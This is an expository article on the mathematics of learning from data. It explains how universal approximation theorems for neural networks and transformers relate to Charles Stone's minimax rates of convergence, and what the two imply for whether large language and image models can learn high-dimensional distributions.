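# Universal approximation and the statistical limits on learning distributions: what Stone's minimax results imply for large models

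## Representing a distribution, estimating it from data, and training a model to do so

Universal approximation theorems describe what neural networks can represent. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and these theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any function or probability distribution in a very broad class as closely as desired. Minimax theorems describe how fast anyone can learn an unknown function or distribution from a finite amount of data. The statistician Charles J. Stone published the classic ones for smooth functions in 1980 and 1982. The learning rates they allow are impractically slow when each example consists of many numbers.

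Both results are relevant to large language and image models because these are neural networks trained on finite collections of text or images to produce more of the same kind. Some people use the approximation theorems to argue that such models can learn anything, while others use Stone's theorems to argue that the models cannot have learned what they seem to have learned. Judging either argument requires separating three questions, which are whether a good model exists, whether the data are enough to identify it, and whether training finds it.

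### Distributions over images and texts

A probability distribution gives every possible event a probability between 0 and 1. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of dimension d = 12,288. A distribution over such images spreads a total probability of 1 over that space. The distribution of photographs puts nearly all of it on a tiny part of the space, since almost every point in the space looks like television static. If brightness varies continuously, each exact image has probability zero, so we describe the distribution with a density, a function p(x) whose integral over a region is the region's probability.

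A text is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) from a fixed vocabulary. One could in principle list every possible text with its probability, so a distribution over texts can be described without a density.

Nobody has access to either distribution, only to a sample of n examples, which the theory assumes are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. An estimator is any rule that turns a sample into a guess at the unknown distribution. Building a histogram is one such rule, and so is training a large language model.

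A conditional distribution is the distribution of one thing given the value of another, such as an image given its caption. If y is a number, its average given x, written E[y|x], is called the regression function. It is the best possible predictor of y under squared error (Bach, 2026, *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*), but it contains less information than the conditional distribution. For example, when y is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the regression function equals 5, a value y never takes.

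Language models work with conditional distributions throughout. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the chain rule of probability turns these into a distribution over whole texts:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "cat" 0.02 after "the", "sleeps" 0.05 after "the cat", and the end of the text 0.2 after that. The complete text "the cat sleeps" then has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00002. This multiplication is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. So a model with the right next-token probabilities after every possible beginning has the right distribution over texts, and sampling one token at a time from those probabilities draws a text from that distribution.

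### Four distances between distributions

"Close to the true distribution" has several meanings, and a theorem that holds for one may not hold for another. For example, suppose a pixel has three possible shades with true probabilities ½, ½ and 0, and a model assigns them ½, ¼ and ¼. The table compares the two distributions, first with the shades at brightness 0, 1 and 2, then with the third shade moved to brightness 10.

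| Distance | Definition | Shades at 0, 1, 2 | Shades at 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | square root of the summed (for densities, integrated) squared differences | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total variation | largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence | average, under the true distribution, of log₂(true probability / model probability) | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
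| Wasserstein | least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Only the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, which makes it a natural choice for images, where a slightly wrong shade is a small error. KL divergence is not symmetric. It is finite if the true probabilities are ½, ½, 0 and the model's are ½, ¼, ¼, but infinite if the two are swapped, because the model then gives zero probability to an outcome that happens a quarter of the time.

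KL divergence matters most for language models because their training minimises it. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that this loss, averaged over the true distribution, equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant, the entropy of the data. The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model's average loss can fall below it. The KL divergence is the excess above this minimum, and it adds up along a text, so an excess of 0.01 bits per token comes to 10 bits over a thousand tokens.

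### Three sources of error

Suppose someone wants to recover a sine curve from noisy points scattered around it. The regression function is the sine curve, and the model class is the set of all networks with a single hidden layer of some fixed width, or number of units. The expected risk R(f) of a curve f is its average loss on a new example. Even the true curve has some risk because of the noise.

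Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the remaining, avoidable error into three parts:

R(trained) − R(truth) = [R(best in class) − R(truth)] + [R(best fit) − R(best in class)] + [R(trained) − R(best fit)]

Here "best in class" is the network with the lowest expected risk, which one could find only by knowing the true distribution. "Best fit" is the network with the lowest average loss on the sample, and "trained" is the network the training algorithm returns. Averaged over possible samples, the three brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error.

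The approximation error involves no data. In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) constructs a network whose output is a staircase, with one hidden unit per step. If the target curve on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope at most M, a staircase of M/ε steps (rounded up) stays within ε of it everywhere. One full period of a sine wave has a maximum slope of 2π, so 63 units are enough for an error of 0.1, and 629 are enough for 0.01.

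Estimation error arises because the sample is finite and noisy. With few points, a flexible curve can fit the noise. In the textbook account given by Bottou and Bousquet, a larger class of functions has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, and more examples reduce only the estimation error.

Bach's textbook *Learning Theory from First Principles* (2025) gives an example of optimisation error. Bach fitted one-dimensional curves with networks of 5, 32 and 100 units, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. The 5-unit networks fitted badly, but Bach points out that better networks of that size exist and that training got stuck before reaching them.

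Bach also saw no overfitting when the network grew from 32 units to 100, which doesn't fit the textbook picture well. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, extended this kind of experiment to networks of up to 10,000 units, training 100 networks at each width on 80 noisy points from a sine curve. They measured the bias (how far the average of the trained curves lies from the truth) and the variance (how much the curves differ from one another when the sample and the random starting weights change). Both fell as the networks grew. The part of the variance due to the choice of sample rose slowly and then levelled off, while the part due to the starting weights shrank.

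Bias and variance correspond only loosely to approximation and estimation error, so this does not refute the three-part split, but it does reveal a weakness. Bottou and Bousquet assumed, for simplicity, that the best fit is unique. A network with 10,000 units can pass through 80 points in countless ways, some smooth and some erratic, and all of them are best fits to the sample. The training algorithm determines which one is found, so estimation and optimisation no longer separate cleanly. According to Bach's lecture notes, part of the answer is the size of the weights. For networks with one hidden layer, the standard bound on estimation error depends on a norm of the weights divided by √n, and not on the number of units. A very wide network with small weights can therefore belong to a class that is small as measured by that norm.

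Theorems that bound all three errors at once are hard to prove. Welper and Keene (2025) explain in *Approximation, Estimation and Optimization Errors for a Deep Neural Network* that optimisation theory works best when there are more weights than examples, while classical estimation theory requires more examples than weights. They bound all three errors together, but only for a network in which training adjusts a single layer.

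For large models, the limit on computing time also matters. Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale when it is limited by the number of examples, and large-scale when it is limited by computing time. In the large-scale case, it can be better to optimise less precisely and use the time saved to process more examples. Stochastic gradient descent was among the worst optimisers in their comparison but gave some of the best results on new data, though their analysis was for models much simpler than deep networks.

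The same breakdown of the error applies to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), the approximation error is the average log-ratio between the true next-token probabilities and those of the best transformer in the class, which is again a KL divergence. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) adds a fourth term for the error from using only a limited stretch of the past. The bounds in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) keep the old trade-off, in which a larger network reduces the approximation term but increases the statistical one.

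### From existence to gradient descent

The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew the distinctions more finely in the *Notebooks* entry *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024). It lists eight different things that one might mean by "this class of models can learn this function":

1. Some model in the class equals the function exactly.
2. Models in the class come arbitrarily close to the function.
3. If the function is the truth, it is the one model in the class with the lowest expected loss.
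4. No model in the class attains the lowest loss, but any series of models whose loss approaches the minimum also approaches the true function.
5. The best fits to finite samples converge on the true function as the sample grows. This is consistency.
6. Some algorithm delivers estimates that converge in this way.
7. Some algorithm does so in a feasible amount of computing time.
8. The algorithm that nearly everyone uses, gradient descent, does so.

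Shalizi puts universal approximation on rung 2. The first two rungs are pure mathematics about sets of functions. Probability enters on rung 3, finite data on rung 5 and computation on rung 6.

Stone's theorems are not on the ladder because they concern the rate of convergence, while rungs 5 and above guarantee only that an estimator converges. A consistent estimator can still need more examples than anyone could collect. Stone found the best worst-case rate that any estimator can achieve over a class of smooth functions. This limit applies to the best fits of rung 5 and the algorithms of rungs 6 to 8, since all of them are estimators, so a better algorithm or a faster computer cannot overcome it.

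Reaching rung 2 does not automatically lead to the upper rungs. Sutherland shows that a universal class of networks can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of any finite set of points, so no fixed sample size can guarantee a given accuracy for every possible distribution. One can still learn with a series of growing classes, but the number of examples required then depends on the target. Computation is a separate obstacle, because finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single unit of the most common type under squared loss, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yet rung 8 does not strictly depend on rung 5. In the sine-curve experiment, many best fits would have been terrible, but gradient descent found reasonable ones.

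### The two arguments

Sutherland sums up the popular reading of universal approximation as "Neural networks can do anything!!", and gives an example that is hard to beat for ambition: some network closely approximates the next bit of a very smart human's reply to any message of up to 128,000 bytes. A more practical version comes from Reed and colleagues, who built Gato, a single network for many different tasks, in 2022. In a passage that Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, quote, they held that scaling up data, computing power and parameters can produce a generally capable agent. Put as premises, the optimistic argument runs:

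1. What a language or image model has to learn is a probability distribution, or a set of conditional distributions.
2. These distributions belong to the broad class that universal approximation theorems cover.
3. So for any desired accuracy, some large enough network represents them to that accuracy.
4. With enough data and computing power, training finds such a network or one nearly as good.
5. Therefore a large enough model, with enough training, can learn any distribution of text or images.

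Liao and colleagues themselves argue in the opposite direction. They cite Stone's 1982 paper for a lower bound on the error of any estimator when all one knows about a function is that its slope is bounded: the worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−1/(2+d)). At that rate, halving the error takes 2^(2+d) times as many examples, which is 4,096 times as many when d is 10. Their target is the single "monolithic" model that learns every task in the full high-dimensional space, and their remedy is to divide the work among specialised agents. The pessimistic argument in its general form goes further:

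1. A trained model is an estimator, since training turns a finite sample into a guess at the unknown distribution.
2. By Stone's theorems, the number of examples that any estimator needs for a given worst-case accuracy over a class of smooth functions or densities grows exponentially with the dimension d.
3. Images and texts have dimensions in the thousands or more.
4. Nothing about the true distribution of images or texts, beyond a modest degree of smoothness, makes it easier to learn than the worst case.
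5. No training set comes anywhere near the size that premises 2 to 4 require.
6. Therefore large models cannot have learned the distribution of text or images, and their apparent success must have some other explanation, such as memorised examples or tests that are too easy.

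## What universal approximation theorems prove, for functions and for distributions

Premises 2 and 3 of the optimistic argument rest on theorems that go back to 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single hidden layer, which have the form

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

The input x is a list of d numbers, and N is the width. Each unit takes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs, adds a constant b and applies the activation function σ, here an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that rises from 0 to 1. Cybenko proved the following:

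*For every continuous function f on the unit cube [0,1]^d and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a width N and weights for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube.*

The function f and the tolerance are fixed before the width, so the width may depend on both, and the theorem doesn't limit how large it is. The theorem also doesn't involve data, since the weights may be chosen using the value of f at every point of the cube.

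In the same year, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) covered all Borel measurable functions, a class so broad that functions outside it are hard to construct. The result holds "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available". Closeness has to mean something weaker here, because these functions can jump, and no continuous curve stays within 0.1 of a jump from 0 to 1. But a steep ramp differs from the jump only on a short interval, as Sutherland points out, and the probability that an input lands there shrinks towards zero as the ramp gets steeper.

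The activation function does not need to be S-shaped. Hornik (1991) showed that any continuous, bounded, non-constant activation works, and later results extended this to almost any activation that is not a polynomial. The phrase "can be learned" in Hornik's abstract is unfortunate, because the theorem proves that suitable weights exist and does not address learning.

### A proof in one dimension

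Sutherland's staircase, which needs about M/ε units for a curve g of slope at most M, gives a complete proof for d = 1. Let σ be a hard threshold that equals 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards. Place the thresholds at b₀ = 0, b₁ = ε/M, b₂ = 2ε/M and so on, and set

G(x) = g(0) + Σ [g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ₋₁)], summed over all i ≥ 1 with bᵢ ≤ x

Each unit adds the amount by which g changed since the previous threshold. These changes telescope, so G(x) equals g(b_k), where b_k is the last threshold at or below x. The distance from b_k to x is at most ε/M and the slope of g is at most M, so g(x) and g(b_k) differ by at most ε.

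For g(x) = x² with ε = 0.5, the slope is at most 2, so four units are enough, with thresholds at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At x = 0.6 the network outputs 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25, and the true value is 0.36.

Cybenko's smooth sigmoids can replace the steps, because multiplying a sigmoid's input by a large constant makes it almost a step. In the short stretch where the sigmoid is still rising, the extra error is at most the height of the step, which is no more than ε.

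For inputs with more than one dimension, Sutherland starts with sums of exponentials such as a₁exp(w₁·x) + a₂exp(w₂·x). Because exponents add, the product of two such sums is another such sum. This property is the main condition of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem (named after Marshall Stone, not the statistician Charles Stone), which then implies that these sums can approximate any continuous function on the cube as closely as desired. Each exponential depends only on the single number w·x, so a one-dimensional staircase of sigmoids can replace it, which again gives a network with one hidden layer.

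### Polynomials, kernels and lookup tables

Neural networks share this property with many older, simpler methods. Weierstrass proved it for polynomials in the nineteenth century. Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026), in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, call the property density and give polynomials, ratios of polynomials and radial basis function networks as examples of families that have it. Radial basis function networks are a kernel method that adds up identical bumps centred at different points.

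The simplest universal approximator is a lookup table, which divides the cube into small cells and stores one value of f for each. A continuous function barely changes within a small enough cell, so the table is accurate everywhere. The staircase was also a lookup table, written as a network. Sutherland adds that large decision trees can approximate anything just as well, though people mention this less often.

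Universality therefore can't explain why neural networks succeed where lookup tables fail. If it implied that a large enough network can learn the distribution of photographs, it would imply the same about a large enough table, and nobody expects a table to learn it.

Mhaskar and colleagues distinguish density from the degree of approximation, which is how small the error gets for a model of a given size. Model families differ mostly in their degree of approximation.

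### Turning noise into a distribution

Many models represent a distribution over images with a generator, a function G that turns random noise z into an image G(z). The model's distribution is the distribution of these outputs. As with functions, a network can come arbitrarily close to any target distribution, at least in Wasserstein distance, and the proofs show what kind of network can do this.

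Lu and Lu (2020), in *A Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Neural Networks for Expressing Probability Distributions*, draw k points from the target distribution. If k is large, the distribution that gives each point a probability of 1/k is close to the target. They then divide the noise space into k regions of equal probability and map each region to a different point. A network of ReLU units, whose activation is max(0, x), can compute a function whose gradient is exactly this map. They use the gradient because an ordinary network's output is continuous, and a continuous function cannot map one connected region of noise onto separate clusters. The resulting generator is a lookup table for distributions, since it picks at random from k stored examples.

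Yang, Li and Wang (2021), in *On the capacity of deep generative networks for approximating distributions*, proved that a generative network can approximate a target distribution of any dimension using a single random number as its noise input. They assume little about the target beyond tails that are not too heavy, and their proof also uses a distribution on finitely many points as an intermediate step.

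In *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks*, Perekrestenko, Eberhard and Bölcskei (2021) approximate every distribution on a bounded region by transforming one uniform random number. They replace the target with a histogram that approximates it, then fill the histogram with a very long zigzag. They build the zigzag from a tooth-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function ten times in succession gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth, which a ReLU network with only 107 nonzero weights can compute. If z is uniform between 0 and 1, the points (z, height of the sawtooth at z) lie on a curve that crosses the unit square from bottom to top and back 512 times. Their distribution is within 0.001 of the uniform distribution on the square in Wasserstein distance.

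In total variation, however, the distance is 1, the largest possible. The curve has no area, so the uniform distribution gives it probability zero, while the generator's outputs all lie on it. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the generator's is infinite for the same reason. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that when the noise has fewer dimensions than the target's intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the data vary), neither total variation nor KL divergence can approach zero. Whether a generator can approximate "any distribution" therefore depends on the distance used, and most of these theorems use one that can be small even when total variation and KL divergence are large.

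### The training sample is also a distribution

In *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, Hongkang Yang (2022) points out that a generator that can approximate any distribution can also approximate the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples a probability of 1/n. The theorem that implies some network can produce new photographs therefore also implies that some network can only repeat the training set.

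The usual training loss doesn't favour the first network over the second, because the loss is an average over the sample and repeating the sample minimises it. Yang proves for an idealised model that if training converges, it converges to the empirical distribution. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the model then grows without limit, because the model eventually gives almost no probability to anything outside the sample.

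Training can still pass close to the true distribution on the way. After training time t, Yang's bound on the KL divergence is the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/t and the other to t/√n. Stopping when the two terms are equal gives a bound that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), with almost no dependence on dimension. The bound assumes that the true distribution has a finite norm in the space of functions that the model uses. This assumption is demanding in high dimension, as the discussion of Barron's theorem below explains. The good result depends on when training stops and what the target is like, not on universality.

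### Transformers and finite texts

A transformer turns a sequence of vectors, one per token, into another sequence of vectors. It alternates attention layers, which mix information between positions, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved that transformers with positional encodings can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Positional encodings are vectors added to the tokens to mark their places. Without them, reordering a transformer's input only reorders its output in the same way.

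The proof follows the familiar pattern. *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation* (2020) sketches the first step, which replaces the target with a piecewise constant function, a lookup table over sequences. Attention layers then compute what Yun and colleagues call a contextual mapping, which gives each token a code that depends on the whole sequence, so "bank" gets different codes in different sentences. Feed-forward layers turn each code into the stored output.

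Applying this to language takes a few more steps. A language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_V into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_V)]

If the true next-token probabilities are all positive, setting each score to the logarithm of the true probability reproduces them exactly. If some are zero, a low enough score brings the model's probability as close to zero as desired. Texts of bounded length have only finitely many possible beginnings, so some continuous function matches the required scores at every beginning. A transformer that reads each beginning separately can therefore come close to all of these scores.

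Yun and colleagues measure the error as an average over a continuum of inputs, which allows large errors at individual points, and real texts are individual points. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the largest error over all inputs, for targets that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. The function that passes through the required scores can satisfy this condition.

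Small errors in the scores add up to only a small error over a whole text. If every score is within ε of its target, each log-probability is within 2ε of its target, so the KL divergence is at most 2ε nats per token. With scores accurate to 0.001, the divergence over a thousand tokens is at most 2 nats, or about 3 bits.

So some transformer can approximate any distribution over texts of bounded length arbitrarily closely in KL divergence, the same measure that training minimises. This is stronger than the result for images. But the table used in the proof is enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 possible beginnings of exactly ten tokens.

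### The price in parameters

The standard estimate of how large a network must be is that, for functions with p bounded derivatives, N parameters give an error of about N^(−p/d). Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, collect proofs of this rate for polynomials, for piecewise polynomials on a grid and for kernels. At this rate, an error of ε requires about ε^(−d/p) parameters. The table gives this number for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

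| Dimension d | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^50 | 10^10 |
| 12,288 (a 64 × 64 colour image) | 10^12,288 | 10^6,144 | 10^1,229 |

For the image, bringing the count down to a trillion parameters would take a function with about 1,000 bounded derivatives.

A counting argument explains the exponent. We can divide the cube into cells of side δ and place a small bump in each, pointing up or down independently of the others. Narrow bumps must be low, because halving a bump's width at the same height doubles its first derivative and quadruples its second. With p bounded derivatives, the height can be at most about δ^p. There are δ^(−d) cells, so a model that gets within a fraction of the bump height for every such pattern needs about δ^(−d) bits to encode the directions of nearly all the bumps. Setting ε = δ^p gives ε^(−d/p) bits.

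The transformer construction by Jiao and colleagues for functions of smoothness p ≤ 1 also needs about ε^(−d/p) parameters, where d is the number of tokens times the number of coordinates per token. They note that this matches the best known bounds for ordinary feed-forward networks of fixed depth.

The theorems for distributions have the same exponential growth with dimension d. Lu and Lu need up to (C/ε)^d stored points for an error of ε in Wasserstein distance, where C is a constant. In maximum mean discrepancy, another distance, they need only about 1/ε² points in any dimension. The dimension drops out because this distance is an easier test. It compares only the averages of a restricted set of smooth functions under the two distributions, and a moderate number of sample points gets those averages right. For Wasserstein distance, Yang and colleagues can replace d in the exponent with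 the data's intrinsic dimension, which helps only if the data have low-dimensional structure.

All these figures are for the hardest function in a class, and a random pattern of bumps is hard because it has no short description. Sutherland notes that representing every function of binary inputs takes networks of exponential width, but that any function a computer can evaluate in T steps has a network of size proportional to at most T². The process that produces human text may well be closer to a computation of this kind than to a random table, but that is an assumption about the target, which the universal approximation theorems do not prove.

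### Barron's theorem

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a class of functions for which the rate of approximation doesn't depend on the dimension. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and Barron's norm C adds up the sizes of all the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. If C is finite, a network with one hidden layer of N units can approximate the function with an average error of about C/√N in any dimension. With C = 1, an error of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000 units.

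The reason is that a function with a finite norm is a mixture of infinitely many hidden units with a total weight of about C. Averaging N of these units, drawn at random, gives an error proportional to 1/√N, just as an opinion poll's error depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

However, C can grow exponentially with the dimension. In the bump example, ten dimensions with ten cells per side give 10^10 bumps, each of height 1 and pointing up or down at random. Describing this pattern takes about 10^10 waves of size about 10^(−5) each, so the sizes add up to about 10^5 before they are multiplied by frequency. Barron's bound then guarantees an error of 0.5 only with at least (10^5/0.5)² = 4 × 10^10 units, which is more than one per bump.

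Mao and Xu make this precise by counting how many distinguishable functions a class contains. For ReLU units, they find that the class of functions with a bounded norm of Barron's type is about as varied as the class of functions with (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives. For the 64 by 64 image, that is more than 6,000 derivatives. Functions in the first class need not be that smooth, since a single ReLU unit has a small norm despite its kink. Polynomials would achieve the same rate on the second class.

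### Counting bits instead of weights

Some constructions appear to beat the exponential without restricting the target. The most extreme example in Mao and Xu's paper has three parameters:

G(x) = θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos⌊θ₃x⌋)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Suitable values of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ bring G as close as desired to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. Rounding cuts the interval into numbered cells, and θ₃ sets how many there are. The inner cosine gives each cell its own fixed number. Because these numbers have no exact whole-number relations, some enormous θ₂ makes the outer cosine nearly right in every cell at once, and θ₁ adjusts the scale. All the information about the target is in the digits of θ₂. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved that continuous functions of many variables can be built from functions of one, so a fixed number of parameters is enough in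 any dimension.

This gets around the limit only if one counts parameters. A computer stores each parameter in a limited number of bits, and m bits can distinguish at most 2^m functions. The argument with the bumps counts bits, so it shows that no method of encoding functions with p bounded derivatives in m bits has a worst-case error that falls faster than about m^(−p/d).

Deep ReLU networks give a less artificial example. Known constructions with N parameters achieve an error of N^(−2p/d), so they need only the square root of the number of parameters otherwise required. For d = 10, p = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means 10^5 parameters instead of 10^10. But these constructions allow very large weights, and a small change in one weight can grow exponentially as it passes through the layers. Mao and Xu estimate that about N² bits per weight are enough to keep the result accurate. Here that is 10^10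 bits per weight and 10^15 bits in total, compared with a theoretical minimum of around 10^10 for any construction. They acknowledge that a more careful construction might need fewer bits, so the 10^15 figure does not show that deep networks are worse than older methods.

Perekrestenko and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for distributions. When the target is a histogram, the number of bits needed to encode their generator network matches the theoretical minimum for any method of encoding such distributions.

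Bits are also the right unit for actual language and image models, which typically store each weight in 16 bits or fewer. If these models represent their targets well with the bits they have, the targets must be much simpler than the worst case. One possible explanation is compositional structure, where a function consists of steps that each depend on few variables.

### The premise that the theorems support

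Universal approximation theorems support premise 3 of the optimistic argument, that some large enough network represents the target to any desired accuracy. They can do so because premise 2 is also sound. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem of Perekrestenko and colleagues covers every distribution of images, with accuracy measured in Wasserstein distance. There are finitely many texts of bounded length, so a network can approximate any distribution over them in KL divergence. But the theorems put no upper limit on the network's size, and for the worst targets it would be too large for any computer that anyone could build. The theorems don't support premise 4, that training on enough data finds such a network, because they apply equally to a network that has memorised its training set.

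## Stone's theorems: the fastest rate at which any method can learn a smooth function or density

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument rests on two papers by Charles Stone (not the Marshall Stone of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem). In 1977 Charles Stone had already proved that a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts y at a point by averaging the y-values of the closest examples, is consistent whenever y² has a finite average. That result assumes no smoothness, but it does not show how fast the error falls. No estimator has an error that falls at a guaranteed rate for all distributions. Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk (2005), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data*, trace the proof of this to Cover and Devroye. To get a rate, one has to assume something about the regression function, and Stone assumed that it was smooth.

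A function has smoothness p = k + γ, where k is a whole number and γ is above 0 and at most 1, if each of its partial derivatives of order k changes by at most C × (distance)^γ between any two points, for some constant C. For example, the slope is at most C when p = 1, while for p = 2 it may be large but changes by at most C per unit of distance.

### The error at one point

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, asked how accurately n examples determine an unknown function at a single given point. The regression version of the theorem has these assumptions:

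- The examples (x, y) are independent draws from one distribution, and x has d coordinates.
- Near the point, the density of x stays between two positive constants, so examples are neither absent nor piled up there.
- Near the point, the variance of the noise in y also stays between two positive constants.
- The noise belongs to a well-behaved family. Stone's examples are the normal, exponential, Poisson, geometric and yes/no distributions.
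- The regression function is a known function plus an unknown one of smoothness p.

Under these assumptions, Stone proved that the optimal rate for the error at the point is

n^(−r), with r = p/(2p + d)

For estimating a derivative of order m instead of the function's value, r is (p − m)/(2p + d), so derivatives are harder to learn than values.

The rate n^(−r) is optimal if it meets two conditions. First, no estimator can converge faster. For every estimator and every constant c, some function in the class makes the error exceed c·n^(−r) with a probability that does not shrink to zero as n grows, and for small c this probability is close to 1. Second, some estimator achieves the rate. If c is large enough, its error stays below c·n^(−r) with probability close to 1, whichever function in the class is true.

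The density version has the same rate. Here the examples have no y, and the unknown density is a known density multiplied by 1 + g, where g has smoothness p and lies between −1 and 1.

Stone also considered what happens when the assumptions fail. If the noise vanishes at the point, or the density of x becomes infinite there, a faster rate is probably possible. If the density of x falls to zero there, even the stated rate probably cannot be achieved.

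### The error over a region

An estimator could be poor at one point and good nearly everywhere else. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, ruled this out for regression by measuring the error over a whole bounded region. The optimal rate for the root mean squared error is again n^(−p/(2p+d)), and it is the same for every other L^q error with finite q, which averages the q-th power of the error instead of its square. The rate for the largest error anywhere in the region is slightly slower, (log n / n)^(p/(2p+d)), because the noise will be unusually misleading somewhere in a large region. With p = 1 the exponent is 1/(2 + d), which gives the bound that Liao and colleagues cite against monolithic models.

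The assumptions resemble Stone's 1980 assumptions. According to Liu's lecture notes *Nonparametric Regression and White Noise Model* (2014), the main additions are that very large noise values must be exponentially rare and that the inputs must cover the whole region. Stone left open whether the inputs must be bounded. Kohler and colleagues showed that, for p ≤ 1, the rate still holds for unbounded inputs if the average of ‖x‖^β is finite for some β above 2p, but can fail if this average is finite only for some β below 2p.

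### A bump that n examples cannot detect

The proof that no estimator does better uses a very small set of candidate functions. For the value at one point, two candidates are enough:

1. The true function is either a known function or the same function plus a bump centred on the point. The bump has width h and height h^p, which is about as high as smoothness p allows, for the reason given in the counting argument for network size.
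2. Only examples that land inside the bump help to distinguish the two candidates. Since the density of x is bounded, there are about n·h^d of them.
3. The bump shifts each of their y-values by about h^p. Each value also carries noise of standard deviation σ, which averaging reduces to σ/√(n·h^d).
4. The noise hides the shift if h^p is no larger than σ/√(n·h^d), which is the same as n·h^(2p+d) ≤ σ².
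5. Taking σ = 1, the largest undetectable bump has n·h^(2p+d) ≈ 1. Solving for h gives h = n^(−1/(2p+d)), so its height is h^p = n^(−p/(2p+d)).
6. An estimator that was reliably accurate to within half this height could be used to detect the bump. Nobody can detect it reliably, so every estimator must have an error of at least half the height, with substantial probability, for one of the two candidates.

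Steps 3 and 4 consider only averaging as a way to detect a bump. Stone's proof covers every method of detection by using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the entire sample under one candidate divided by its probability under the other. As long as n·h^(2p+d) stays bounded, the logarithm of this ratio stays bounded on average, so a person who began by giving each candidate a probability of ½ would often still be unsure after seeing all n examples. With normal noise, if the squared shifts at the n inputs add up to σ², the best possible test picks the wrong candidate 31% of the time.

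Suppose n = 100,000, σ = 1 and p = 2. In one dimension, the undetectable bump has width 0.1 and height 0.01. About 10,000 examples land in it, and the noise in their average is 0.01, equal to the bump's height. In six dimensions, the bump has width 0.32 and height 0.1. Although it is wider, only about 100 examples land in it, and the noise in their average is 0.1. The same sample therefore leaves an error ten times as large in six dimensions as in one.

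For densities, the randomness of the sample takes the place of the noise. In the six-dimensional example, about 100 of the 100,000 examples fall in the bump's region if the density is flat, and about 110 if it is 10% higher there. But the count varies by about 10 from sample to sample anyway. Stone also lowers the density elsewhere to keep the total probability at 1.

### A region full of bumps

We can bound the error over a region by putting a bump in every part of it. In Kohler and colleagues' version of the argument, each cell of a grid contains a bump that points up or down, as in the counting argument for network size. The unit cube has h^(−d) cells of side h.

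An estimator now has to work out the direction of every bump. Only the examples in a bump's own cell carry information about its direction, and they are too few for a reliable guess. If the squared heights of the bump at those examples add up to σ², even the best guess is wrong about 16% of the time. This is lower than the earlier 31% because the two candidates now differ by two bump heights instead of one. Each wrong guess produces an error of at least the height of the bump throughout that cell. Since the estimator guesses wrongly in a constant fraction of the cells, its root mean squared error is at least a constant times h^p, which is again n^(−p/(2p+d)).

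This calculation averages over all patterns of up and down. Some pattern must be at least as bad as the average, so the worst case is too.

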